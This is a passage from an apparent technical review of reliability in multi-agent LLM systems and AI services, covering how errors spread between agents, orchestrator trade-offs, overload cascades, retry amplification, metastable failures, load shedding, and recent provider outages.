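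The 17.2 is a trace-level measure, estimated from the tokens in the logs of the runs. The researchers define it as the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents. They give no formula, and the definition is a poor fit for independent agents, the arrangement with the highest value. These agents exchange no messages, and the study's own error counts record no coordination failures among them. The paper's introduction also makes the common reading more likely, because it describes individual mistakes cascading to the final output.

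Amplification did not help much in predicting success either. In the researchers' regression, a formula that estimates success from many measurements at once, amplification had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). Its combination with the single agent's success rate was significant (p = 0.022), but not after correction for the 19 effects they tested. Each arrangement also had the same amplification value on all six benchmarks, so the regression could not separate amplification from anything else that differs between arrangements.

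The results for independent agents don't count against voting, because the software joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. A right answer from two agents therefore could not override a wrong one from the third.

A direct count of factual errors better shows the effect of checking. Teams in which agents or an orchestrator reviewed the agents' work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while teams of independent agents made 4.6% more. Centralized teams left out needed context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for the single-agent baseline. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, at 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams. The reduction in factual errors did not raise the average success rate, which suggests that losses elsewhere offset much of the benefit of checking.

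### When a team is worth adding

Kim, Gu and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The evidence is weaker than they suggest in calling this the study's most robust finding. Their regression tests the rule with a term that combines the single agent's success rate with the number of agents. This term was significant at first (p = 0.004), but not after the researchers accounted for correlation between results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The p-values they cite as confirmation are for a different term, which shows only that tasks on which a single agent does well tend to go well under every arrangement.

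The rule also has clear exceptions. An orchestrator made results worse on command-line tasks, which were well below the threshold, and debate helped slightly on office tasks, which were well above it. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per model and arrangement, so each success rate is uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way. An unlucky run by the single agent could therefore make a team look like an improvement when it isn't.

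The full regression correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it, but it explained only 37.3% of the variation in success. A version that used only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%. For three newer models, the full regression predicted every time that the hybrid would do best, but the hybrid never did. A designer should therefore test a few arrangements on the actual task instead of relying on the regression.

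### What each tier of summaries loses

Dividing work can also lose information, because an orchestrator usually reads its workers' reports but not everything the workers read. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, a September 2026 preprint by Rong He, models this loss. In the model, a task needs N findings, such as facts from documents or results of tests. The agents at the bottom of a hierarchy discover the findings, and the agents above them write summaries that pass some of the findings upward. The yield is the average number of findings that reach the top agent's final answer.

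An agent that receives b items keeps any one of them with probability:

chance of keeping an item = C × b^(−δ)

Here C is the chance of keeping an item that arrives alone, and δ describes how quickly that chance falls as more items arrive. A single agent that reads all N findings has a yield of N × C × N^(−δ), or C × N^(1 − δ).

In a hierarchy with k tiers of summaries, each agent reads N^(1/k) items, and a finding has to survive k summaries. The smaller groups do not reduce the total loss from crowding. With 100 findings and two tiers, each agent reads only ten items, but each finding pays the penalty for a group of ten twice, and 10^(−δ) × 10^(−δ) equals 100^(−δ). The only difference is that C now applies once per tier:

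yield = C^k × N^(1 − δ)

Extra tiers can never raise the yield in this model, because C is a probability and cannot exceed 1. That conclusion depends on the assumed curve. If agents could summarize up to ten items without loss but did badly with more, a hierarchy with groups of ten would deliver every item.

Rong He estimates C at 0.571 and δ at 0.34. Workers may also misunderstand their instructions, and the preprint estimates that one agent understands another's brief with probability 0.939. Each added tier then multiplies the yield by 0.571 × 0.939, or 0.536, so two tiers deliver about 54% of what a single agent would, three tiers 29%, and four tiers 15%.

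### Whether depth protects the top agent

The preprint's case for hierarchy is that it protects the top agent's context, the text that the agent has available as it works. A worker's context disappears when its subtask ends, but the top agent's lasts for the whole task, so a wrong item there can affect every later decision. If each item that the top agent reads is wrong with probability ε:

chance that the top agent reads nothing wrong = (1 − ε)^(N^(1/k))

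The top agent reads fewer items when there are more tiers. The table applies both formulas to a task with 100 findings. It assumes that 2% of items are wrong and includes the loss from misunderstood briefs.

| Tiers of summaries | Findings in the final answer | Chance that the top agent reads nothing wrong | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 82% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 91% | 3.1 |

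Two tiers do best by this measure. The best number of tiers grows very slowly with the size of the task, reaching three at 10,000 findings and four at a million.

The calculation treats a summary of ten findings as no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. If instead one wrong finding makes the whole summary wrong, each of the ten summaries has an 18% chance of being wrong, and the chance that all ten are right is 13%, the same as with no hierarchy. Extra tiers protect the top agent only if findings are checked at the lower tiers, so that workers leave wrong findings out of their reports more often than right ones. If workers omit both equally often, the top agent sees fewer errors, but the same proportion of the findings it sees are wrong.

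Rong He also acknowledges that the formula overstates failure in one respect, because it counts a single wrong item as total failure even though a long task can often succeed despite one.

### How far to trust the measured constants

None of the three constants comes from measuring what agents include in reports to one another. To estimate C, Rong He used logs of a single research agent running web searches. A search result counted as kept if the agent's next turn mentioned its address or the distinctive words of its title. In the 550 searches that returned only one result, the agent mentioned it 57.1% of the time. But this method counts a useless web page as a loss even when the agent was right to ignore it. A worker's report is also written for the agent that reads it, unlike a list of search results. The true loss per tier may therefore be much smaller than 46%.

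The estimate of δ has a similar weakness. It comes from 600 research runs, in which the agent was less likely to use a web address if it had already seen many others when the address arrived. Harder questions need more searches, and the preprint partly corrects for this by comparing addresses that arrived with similar numbers of opportunities left to open them. Still, an agent may ignore later sources because it already has what it needs. The data also contradict the assumption of a single curve. In the turn right after a search, the agent mentioned about a third of the results whether there were five or 41, and the crowding effect appeared only over the whole run.

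The 0.939 comes from labeled failures in teams of agents and depends almost entirely on one system, Magentic, in which runs with more handoffs went off course more often. A failing run may also produce extra handoffs, which could explain part of this correlation. The model's arithmetic is sound, but a designer would need to measure C on real reports before using it to choose a number of tiers.

Cost may be a better reason than accuracy to add a tier. An agent reprocesses everything it has read at each turn, which adds to the cost, so several short contexts can be cheaper than one long one. By the preprint's estimates, two tiers deliver more than a single agent for the same money once a task needs about 403 findings. Typical coding sessions in its data were far smaller, with a median of 22 tool results for Anthropic's Claude Code and 40 for OpenAI's Codex. Only 7.8% of the sessions used another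 agent. Based on yield and protection alone, a hierarchy would have been recommended for 70.1% of the sessions, but including costs reduced that share to between 0.7% and 11.3%, depending on the estimates used.

### One faulty agent in different teams

Experiments with planted faults test the effect of team structure more directly. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) took six existing systems and made one agent in each faulty. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or altered its messages, changing a fifth of the lines or sentences by default. They did not tell the other agents about the fault. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging which of two texts was better.

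| Structure | How the agents communicate | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each passes work to the next | 23.7% |
| Flat | All exchange messages as equals | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | Equals exchange messages under a higher-level agent | 5.5% |

The arrangements ranked in the same order with both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and with both ways of introducing errors. Because the models are old, the ranking is more informative than the sizes of the losses.

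The researchers attribute the reliability of the hierarchical teams to duplication. In one hierarchical system, two agents debated the same question and a judge chose between their answers, so the judge could compare the faulty agent's answer with a healthy agent's. In the linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the code, and the next agent had only that code to test. An orchestrator whose workers all do different subtasks has no second answer to compare, so the 5.5% figure may not apply to it.

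The design favored the hierarchical systems in two other ways. The faulty agent was always a worker and never the judge, so the experiment measured the benefit of a higher-level agent but not the risk that it fails. One linear and one flat system ran only on programming, where faults did the most damage. Programming performance fell by 22.6% on average across all the systems, compared with 9.9% for mathematics and about 5% for each of the other two tasks.

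Planted errors sometimes improved performance, by as much as 12.1% when the debate system judged texts using GPT-3.5. Without these errors, the agents may have had no disagreement to examine and settled on an answer too quickly, although the result could also reflect the small test of only 80 items.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), in which agents estimated probabilities for prediction markets, gives examples of how each structure can go wrong in its own way. Agents that criticized one another's forecasts talked a correct minority out of its view. A chain of agents turned thin evidence into a confident forecast because the later agents did not check what the earlier ones had found. A team that sought consensus settled near the midpoint. These are single cases, so they don't show how common the failures are.

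### What goes wrong when nobody plants an error

To classify mistakes that arise on their own, researchers often use MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which divides failures into 14 types in three groups. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by studying logs from seven systems, and their dataset now holds 1,642 labeled runs.

| Group | Examples | Share of failures |
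|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating finished steps, ignoring the task's requirements, not knowing when to stop | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, not asking for clarification | 32.3% |
| Checking the result | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or wrongly | 23.5% |

Several failures in the first group can also affect a single agent, so a better arrangement would not remove all of them. But a design change to ChatDev, a system that simulates a software company, improved its results by 9.4%.

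The shares do not show which failures cause a task to fail. Rong He's analysis of the same dataset found at least one failure type in 75.3% of runs, and the rates for the three groups imply that these runs had problems in 2.2 of the groups on average. A badly designed system may produce misaligned agents whose mistakes then pass a weak check, and the labels record all three problems. A language model also did most of the labeling, and *MAESTRO* found that different models acting as judges can disagree about the cause of the same failure.

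*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared failed runs with successful ones and found that wrong checks separated the two better than any other failure type in the MAST taxonomy. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, wrong checks appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Part of that gap follows from the definition, because an agent that approves a wrong answer has necessarily checked it wrongly. The result still confirms that many failures pass through a check that could have stopped them.

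MAST covers teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies further failures among agents that work for different people and keep private information. For example, an agent may never discover that another agent has an ability it needs.

### The orchestrator as checker and as single point of failure

An orchestrator can catch its workers' mistakes, but the whole team depends on it. Suppose it ruins the result with probability q, by misreading the request or combining good work badly. Adding this to the earlier formula gives:

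failure rate = 1 − (1 − q) × (1 − p × (1 − d))^n

Suppose three workers each err independently 10% of the time, and any uncaught error makes the team fail. Without an orchestrator, the team fails 27.1% of the time. An orchestrator that catches half of the workers' errors but ruins 5% of tasks itself lowers the failure rate to 18.5%. If it ruins 20% of tasks, the team fails 31.4% of the time and would do better without it. The break-even point is about 15%.

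| Workers | Error rate of each worker | Highest orchestrator error rate at which it still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 15% |
| 10 | 10% | 42% |
| 3 | 1% | 1.5% |

An orchestrator that catches half the errors is most useful when there are many unreliable workers. As the workers improve, it has fewer errors to catch, and its own mistakes make up a growing share of the failures. This would produce a pattern like the one Kim, Gu and colleagues describe, in which teams help less as single agents get better. The comparison assumes the team could run without an orchestrator. If someone has to divide the work and combine the results anyway, the designer can only choose who does it and how well.

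Real teams show both effects. In the scaling study, centralized teams succeeded 46.3% of the time on average and independent teams 37.0%. But on command-line tasks, the centralized teams succeeded less often, at 27.8% compared with 35.0%. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, errors spread much further from a coordinator than from a worker.

The quality of the orchestrator's model may matter less than the quality of the workers' models. In three pairs of tests on web research, Kim, Gu and colleagues combined a stronger and a weaker model from the same company. Each time, the agents did better when the stronger model ran the workers and the weaker one ran the orchestrator, though only by two to five percentage points. Differences that small could be due to chance on 100 tasks, and the orchestrator's model may matter more on tasks that are harder to divide.

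An orchestrator has difficulty catching its own misreading of a request because work that follows its mistaken brief looks correct to it. Another agent has to compare the result with the original request. To catch errors inside a subtask, a designer can assign the most consequential subtask to two agents, which gives the orchestrator two answers to compare without duplicating the rest of the work.

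## Overload cascades and load reduction

A component that makes no mistakes can still fail when it has to take over the work of others. Suppose five identical servers share a service's requests, and each uses 75% of its capacity. If one stops, the other four take on its requests and run at about 94%. If a second stops, the remaining three would need 125% of their capacity to keep up, so they fall behind or crash.

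If N servers each run at a share u of their capacity and f of them fail, the load on each survivor is:

load per survivor = u × N / (N − f)

When servers fail, the remaining ones can handle the work only if the total load is no more than their combined capacity. A group of five can lose one server if each is running at up to 80% of capacity, but can lose two only at up to 60%. A group of 100 can lose one even at 99%, so larger groups need proportionally less spare capacity to survive a single failure. Two data centers that back each other up must each stay below 50%.

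The operator can also reduce the work. The five servers were doing 3.75 servers' worth of work, and dropping 20% of it leaves 3, which the three remaining servers can just handle. Dropping more is safer, because at 100% load a queue that has already formed never gets shorter. Dropping 28% would reduce their load to 90%.

Servers slow down well before they are full, because requests arrive unevenly. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and random amounts of work, the average time to complete a request is:

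time to complete = time the work itself takes / (1 − load)

Including the wait, a one-second job takes an average of four seconds at 75% load and 16 seconds at 94%. If callers give up after 20 seconds, fewer than 1% give up at 75% load, but 29% do at 94%. Losing one of five servers running at 75% load raises the load on the other four to 94%, which can look like an outage to many users even though those four are still within their capacity.

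### Losing the busiest component

Any of the five servers can take any request, so it doesn't matter which one fails. In many networks, traffic has to follow particular routes, and some nodes carry far more of it than others. In 2002, Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, modeled a network in which every node sends one unit of traffic to every other node along the shortest path. A node's load is the number of shortest paths that run through it, and its capacity is:

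capacity = (1 + α) × initial load

With α = 0.2, for example, every node can carry 20% more than its usual traffic. When a node fails, its traffic takes new routes. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity also fails, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded.

Because every node has the same percentage of spare capacity, a busy node's traffic can overwhelm quiet ones. If a hub carries 1,000 units, nearby routers carry 100 each, and α = 0.2, each router has room for 20 more units, so absorbing the hub's traffic would take 50 routers. The hub could absorb the traffic of any one router.

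Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes, in which a few nodes had far more links than the rest. When each node could carry 20% more than its normal load, removing the busiest node shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even when each node could carry twice its normal load, the same removal shrank the largest connected part of the network by more than 20%. Removing a random node usually did little harm, because most nodes carried little traffic. In networks where every node had three links, neither kind of removal caused a cascade, even with only 5% spare capacity.

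The node with the most links is not always the critical one. On a map of the power grid in the western United States, removing one heavily loaded node cut the largest connected part to less than half its size, even with α = 1, but removing the nodes with the most links did not start a large cascade.

Random failures can also do serious damage if there is almost no spare capacity. In *A model for cascading failures in complex networks*, removing one random node reduced the network's efficiency at carrying traffic by 40% when nodes had only 1% spare capacity. New overloads may also appear far from the original failure, according to *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015), so an operator who watches only the neighboring components may miss them.

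These models leave out repairs, human intervention and users who give up, so they are more useful for deciding which components deserve extra capacity than for predicting how large a real outage will be. In an AI service, the most heavily shared component is often not a model. OpenAI (2026) reports that on June 2, 2026, a configuration change made one internal service connect repeatedly to a component that other services also used, which consumed shared capacity. Some ChatGPT users could not log in, and other customers' requests slowed down before any model started processing them. Codex, the company's coding agent, rejected valid requests because the component that enforces request limits was malfunctioning.

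### How retries multiply the load

Most software retries failed requests. That works well if the fault is brief and affects few requests, but if the cause is overload, every retry adds to it. The effect is much larger when several layers retry independently. Suppose an app calls a gateway, the gateway calls a model server, and the model server calls a database. If the database is down and each of the three callers makes four attempts, one user request can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the database.

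Retries do little harm while failures are rare. If each attempt on the database fails with probability f, independently of the others, and the layers together allow up to n attempts, the average number of attempts per request is:

attempts = (1 − f^n) / (1 − f)

| Chance that an attempt fails | Average attempts if only one layer retries | Average attempts if all three layers retry |
|---|---|---|
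| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 10 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 |

An engineer who tests the system when 10% of attempts fail would see almost no difference between the two designs. The difference appears only in a severe outage, when the database is least able to handle the extra work.

Agents can add further layers of retries. An orchestrator may reassign a subtask when a worker reports an error, and a scheduling program may restart the whole job if the orchestrator fails. If each makes two attempts, the 64 requests become 256. Restarting a job also repeats work that had already succeeded, so an agent that fails on its 90th model call has to repeat 89 successful calls. Repeating work can also duplicate actions such as payments.

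In February 2026, maintenance took one copy of a ChatGPT database offline. OpenAI (2026) reports that the loss of capacity increased the load and that unexpected retries between internal services then amplified the traffic. Some users received errors for 53 minutes, until engineers added capacity and redistributed the requests.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Restoring the lost capacity does not always end the overload. Return to the five servers that normally run at 75%, and suppose that during an outage every request times out and callers make four attempts at each. When all five servers are working again, they receive 4 × 75%, or 300%, of what they can handle. They stay busy, but they finish most requests after the callers have given up, which leads to more retries. For the service to recover, new requests have to fall until:

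new requests as a share of capacity × attempts per request < 1

If each request is attempted four times, the servers can recover only after new requests fall below 25% of capacity, even though they could handle 75% indefinitely before the outage.

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named this pattern "metastable failure" in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). A temporary trigger overloads a system, and the system's own response keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. Bronson and colleagues note that such failures are much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict.

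Operators often accept the risk because a vulnerable system is cheaper to run. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests per second. If a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000 per second with the same database. But if the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests go to the database, ten times what it can handle. If the database then answers too slowly, the cache may not refill, and the overload continues.

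Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, mostly through public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them. Engineers' mistakes, such as faulty configuration changes, and hidden software bugs accounted for about 45% of the triggers, while load surges figured in about 35% of incidents. Outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted more than three days. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade were metastable. The sample consists mainly of failures severe enough for a company to publish a report, so it provides little evidence of how often services recover from brief overloads on their own.

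*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the problem in a small simulation. A server could handle 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. The software calling it resent every unanswered request every four steps, so 20 delayed requests added five requests per step, enough to use up the spare capacity. The server caught up after a short surge in demand, but after a longer one the backlog kept growing even when demand had returned to 30, because the server was spending part of its time on retries of requests it had already answered.

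They argue that overload is only one form of metastable failure. On a commercial gaming platform, a similar cycle made the number of active servers swing up and down. They think the underlying problem is that components that each try to stabilize themselves can destabilize one another. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding the dangerous conditions in advance by combining queueing formulas with simulations and emulated services.

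Two incidents at OpenAI show the difference between ordinary and metastable overload. On July 14, 2026, a routing change sent ChatGPT's web traffic to only part of the available capacity. Engineers reversed the change, and service recovered within about 40 minutes of the first errors (OpenAI, 2026). This overload was ordinary because it ended once its cause was removed. In the other incident, a temporary disruption overloaded the component that authorizes ChatGPT requests. OpenAI found that retries, caching and routing then amplified the overload and prevented a smooth recovery, which fits the definition of a metastable failure. Engineers had to remove sources of traffic and gradually move requests to healthier servers.

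### Refusing work early

Load shedding means deliberately refusing or dropping some work so that a service can complete the rest. How much to shed depends on whether refused callers retry. The five servers in the example have to refuse about two-thirds of new requests to cut them from 75% of capacity to below 25%. Refusing 20% would be enough only if callers stopped retrying. Once the backlog has cleared, the operator can readmit requests gradually.

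Refusals also take work. If refusing a request takes a tenth as much computing as serving it, a server that receives requests at three times its capacity can serve only 78% of its maximum. At ten times its capacity, it spends all its time refusing requests. A service should therefore refuse requests as early as possible, before it looks up the user's account or starts a model.

Huang and colleagues report that operators used direct load shedding in over 55% of the cases. The researchers treated heavy load shedding as one of the signs that a failure was metastable, so the figure partly reflects how they chose the cases. It also doesn't measure how much load shedding contributed to recovery. In one OpenAI incident, engineers switched on load shedding, disabled some retries and added model servers. OpenAI reports that errors returned to normal as the new capacity came online and the pressure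 fell, so the separate effect of shedding is unknown. Some of the capacity that engineers moved had an incompatible configuration, which caused a few more errors.

An admission limit caps how much work a service accepts, which prevents an excessive backlog. For example, a server that completes 10 requests per second and has 200 in progress takes 20 seconds to finish each one. If callers give up after 15 seconds, the server can run at full speed without completing anything in time. Capping the number in progress at 50 would cut the time to five seconds, and the server could immediately reject any further requests with an instruction to retry later.

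Counting requests is a poor way to limit load on a language model because one request may need hundreds of times as much computing as another. Limits based on tokens match the computing needed more closely, but the answer's length is unknown when the service accepts a request. The service has to estimate the length or reserve capacity for the longest answer it allows.

A limit can itself cause an outage. In the June 2 incident, a fault in the system that enforces the limits made Codex refuse valid requests even though customers had not exceeded them. On July 23, 2026, maintenance at an infrastructure provider disrupted OpenAI's traffic in one region. After some service had recovered, the provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with requests, began dropping traffic in other regions (OpenAI, 2026). Engineers had to get the provider to lift the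 protection from critical infrastructure, and the last services recovered about three hours after the initial recovery.

### Slowing down the retries

Reducing retries is often better than refusing new requests, since a retry may produce an answer that nobody is still waiting for. A retry budget caps retries at a fixed share of new requests. If each of three layers may add at most 10%, total load can rise by only about a third (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.33). With four attempts per layer and no budget, it could rise 64-fold. A circuit breaker goes further and temporarily stops all calls to a component after too many have failed.

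Callers can also use exponential backoff, which doubles the wait after each failure, for example from one second to two, four and eight. In the simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, this eliminated the metastable failure. So did having the server handle original requests before retries, which avoided backoff's longer waits. A fixed limit on retries was not enough to rule out the failure. The simulated server had an unlimited queue, and the best remedy may differ in a service where retries are hard to tell from original requests.

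Backoff alone can leave callers retrying at the same time. If 10,000 agents lose their connection at the same moment and all wait ten seconds, their 10,000 requests arrive together. If each instead chooses a random wait of up to 20 seconds, about 500 requests arrive per second. Random waiting lowers the peak but not the total, so it helps when the service can handle the average load and fails only because of the burst.

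Internal maintenance can create the same kind of burst. On March 4, 2026, a scheduling system at OpenAI ran a large batch of queued infrastructure actions at once, which temporarily reduced the capacity available for models. The resulting disruption lasted about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI (2026). Spreading such actions out limits how much capacity is missing at any moment, just as random waiting limits a surge in requests.

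### Doing less work for each request

A language-model service can also keep accepting requests but spend less computing on each. Suppose the three surviving servers face 125% of their capacity. If half the requests go to a smaller model that needs a quarter of the computing, the load falls to 78%. Alternatively, if writing answers accounts for 80% of the work and reading prompts for the rest, halving the length of answers lowers the load to 75%.

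These savings shrink if users or agents respond by asking again. If half the shortened answers lead to a second request, the saving in the last example falls from 40% to 10%. An answer that stops halfway through a computer program may be worse than none, because the caller has to pay for it and then start over. The service also needs the smaller model ready, since loading it during an outage takes time and may use capacity that other requests need.

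Systems that run each step several times and vote on the result can also reduce load by using fewer votes. Going from three attempts per step to one cuts the number of calls by two-thirds. But for the earlier agent with a 1% error rate and independent errors, it also cuts the chance of completing 100 steps from 97% to 37%. An operator could reasonably drop the extra votes for a draft that someone will read anyway, but not for a series of financial transactions, where doing so would replace an overload that users would have noticed with a larger number of silent failures.

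### Disconnecting the least busy parts

Shedding load from a network is harder than shedding it from a group of identical servers, because each node both creates traffic and carries it for others. In 2004, Motter, in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, proposed shutting down some of the least busy nodes immediately after the first failure, before the overload spreads. In his model, the load that a node creates is:

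load created = (average number of links to other nodes + 1) × (number of other nodes)

A node at the edge of the network is far from most others, so its traffic passes through many intermediate nodes. Few routes between other nodes pass through it. Removing it therefore eliminates more load than it shifts to other nodes.

Motter tested load reduction in simulated networks of 5,000 nodes, each able to carry 1.5 times its initial load. He started each cascade by removing the busiest 0.1% of nodes. Without a defense, about 6% of the nodes remained in the largest connected part. When he also removed the right number of low-load nodes, about 60% remained. Cutting the links whose traffic had increased most, instead of removing low-load nodes, made the surviving part about six times as large as without a defense.

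Motter calls the strategy "costless" because it needs no new equipment, but the nodes it disconnects lose their service. When he removed more than about 40% of the nodes, nearly all the remaining damage came from the removals. The method also requires an operator to know the load across the whole network and act before the cascade spreads.

Operators of AI services face a similar choice. Background agents and automatic summaries may create a lot of work for the login system and the database, but few other functions depend on these features, so an operator can switch them off first. When its authorization component was overloaded, OpenAI did something close to this by disabling or reversing changes that had increased traffic. AI services resemble Motter's model only loosely, however, because most software services don't send traffic along the shortest path between users.

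### Who bears the cost

Load reduction protects the service as a whole by making some users worse off. A provider may favor customers who pay for priority and turn away free users, although payment is a poor measure of how urgently someone needs an answer. Delaying overnight jobs usually does less harm than refusing people who are waiting, provided the jobs can still meet their deadlines.

Work that a system refuses also moves elsewhere. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, notes that when a model provider goes down, the programs that sort customer support requests stop working, so customers wait longer. Human staff then have to take over and may become overloaded too. Clear messages help people decide what to do, but OpenAI reported that in one earlier outage, its rate limits reduced incoming traffic while giving many users a misleading error message.

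Which requests an overloaded service refuses matters especially for agents, because a refusal late in a task can waste all the work before it. Suppose an agent needs 100 model calls per task and stops at the first refusal. If the service refuses 1% of calls at random, the agent makes about 63 calls per task on average but completes 37% of its tasks. If the service instead refused 37% of tasks at the start and accepted every call from the rest, it would reduce its load by about the same amount, and the agent would complete 63% of its tasks. To do this, the service needs to know which calls belong to the same task.

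Providers can avoid some refusals by paying for spare capacity. A sixth server would let the service in the opening example lose two and run the other four at 94% of capacity. After a shortage of capacity for ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI said it would maintain reserve capacity across the affected subscription plans and check it before and after moving servers between plans. It also planned to test that retries would not add to the load. Idle reserve chips are expensive, and the provider or its customers pay for them every day, not only during an outage.

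### How backups can spread a failure

Redundancy can make an overload worse if the backup has too little spare capacity. In the outage with the misleading error messages, the software that manages one of ChatGPT's server clusters ran out of memory. Engineers moved traffic to a healthy cluster and added servers there. All the servers in that cluster depended on its management software, and the added ones sent it more requests than it could handle, so the second cluster failed too. Engineers recovered by giving the management software more memory and rebalancing the traffic.

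The same thing can happen between companies. Many businesses configure their software to switch to another model provider when their usual one fails. This works for a single customer, but the second provider may not have enough spare capacity if thousands switch at once. Suppose a large provider is handling 60 units of work and a small one is handling 20, which is 75% of the small one's capacity. If the large provider fails and only 10% of its work moves to the small one, the small provider's load rises to 98% of capacity. The large provider is like the busy hub in Motter and Lai's model, because a small share of its traffic is a large increase for its neighbor.

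Automatic switching makes the shift faster, since agents may all detect the failure within seconds and follow the same rule, while people would notice at different times and many would wait. Designers can reduce the risk by moving traffic gradually, switching only urgent work, and reserving capacity with the second provider in advance. They also need to prevent agents from switching back all at once when the first provider recovers.

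Thoughtworks warns that a second provider also complicates a system, because different models produce different results and the customer has to keep testing its product with each one. Using another host for the same model avoids much of that testing, but the host must have its own spare capacity, and the customer is still exposed to the model's own mistakes. Thoughtworks also suggests simpler fallbacks, such as keyword search with a notice that the AI feature is unavailable. These reduce the load on model providers instead of moving it from one to another.

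### Outages with other or unknown causes

Widespread outages can occur without overload. One of OpenAI's outages began with a configuration update that was incompatible with the running version of an internal service. According to OpenAI, that service could no longer retrieve essential user data, which disrupted logins and conversations. Spare capacity would not have helped if every server had the same incompatible configuration.

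A global Microsoft outage interrupted Outlook, Teams and the company's AI assistant, Copilot. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* reports that Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade and traced that failure to a "latent defect" in a network fix. Microsoft said that AI and agents were not the cause. Its explanation does not establish that the remaining servers became overloaded, though a failed upgrade can reduce capacity while demand stays the same.

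The outages of September 3, 2026 are harder to interpret because ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had problems at the same time. Walker (2026) noted that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down together. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives each company's explanation.

| Service | Timing on September 3, Pacific Time | Company's explanation |
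|---|---|---|
| Grok | About three and a half hours from 6:30 a.m. | Outage at a computing center in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | About 7:43 to 8:17 a.m., with more errors later | Routing error in the first period |
| Claude | Over by 9:16 a.m. | Infrastructure issue |

Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) gives the starting time for Grok's outage. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologized to companies that use its data centers but did not name them. Anthropic may have been one of them, since Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists it among the users of a SpaceXAI data center in Memphis. A shared data center could therefore explain the failures of both Grok and Claude, but neither company has confirmed this. Xinhua reports no confirmed common cause for the three outages.

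A link between Claude and Grok would make the coincidence much less surprising. Suppose each service is down 1% of the time, in independent outages that last an hour on average. All three would then be down together about once every 38 years. But if a single event took down both Claude and Grok, only that event and a ChatGPT outage would have to overlap. This would happen about once every seven months if such events were as common as the other outages. The 1% figure is invented, and outages may cluster at busy times of day, so the calculation cannot show that a link exists.

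Some services failed because they depended on others. The coding tool Cursor uses models from several providers, and it blamed its problems on Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Using several providers did not protect it when two failed together. User reports of trouble with Google's Gemini also rose, but Google never confirmed a full outage.

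OpenAI attributed the first ChatGPT errors to routing, and its status page gives no cause for the trouble that day. People or agents leaving Grok and Claude might still have overloaded ChatGPT, since Grok's outage began more than an hour before ChatGPT's. Traffic records could settle the question. If they did, requests to ChatGPT should have risen before its errors began. If requests rose only afterwards, it is more likely that ChatGPT's own users were retrying.

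## Checks, isolation and recovery between components

To stop a component from passing on a wrong answer, a designer can put a check between it and the next component. The next component then receives only work that passes the check, and the first redoes the rest. Reducing the load on the first component does not stop it from passing on wrong answers.

### What an imperfect check is worth

Suppose a check catches a share d of errors but also rejects a share f of correct results (its false-alarm rate). The agent repeats each rejected step until an attempt passes. If every attempt is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then:

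share of attempts that pass = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)

error rate after the check = p(1 − d) / (share of attempts that pass)

The table applies these formulas to the agent that errs on 1% of its steps.

| Errors caught | False alarms | Success over 100 steps | Attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | No check | 37% | 1 |
| 50% | 0% | 60% | 1.01 |
| 90% | 0% | 90% | 1.01 |
| 90% | 10% | 89% | 1.12 |
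| 90% | 33% | 86% | 1.51 |
| 90% | 90% | 37% | 10 |

If a check catches 90% of errors and raises no false alarms, each task requires about 100 checks and one repeated step. Running every step three times and voting on the result raises the task success rate to 97% but takes 200 extra attempts. A check would have to catch 97% of errors to match that success rate.

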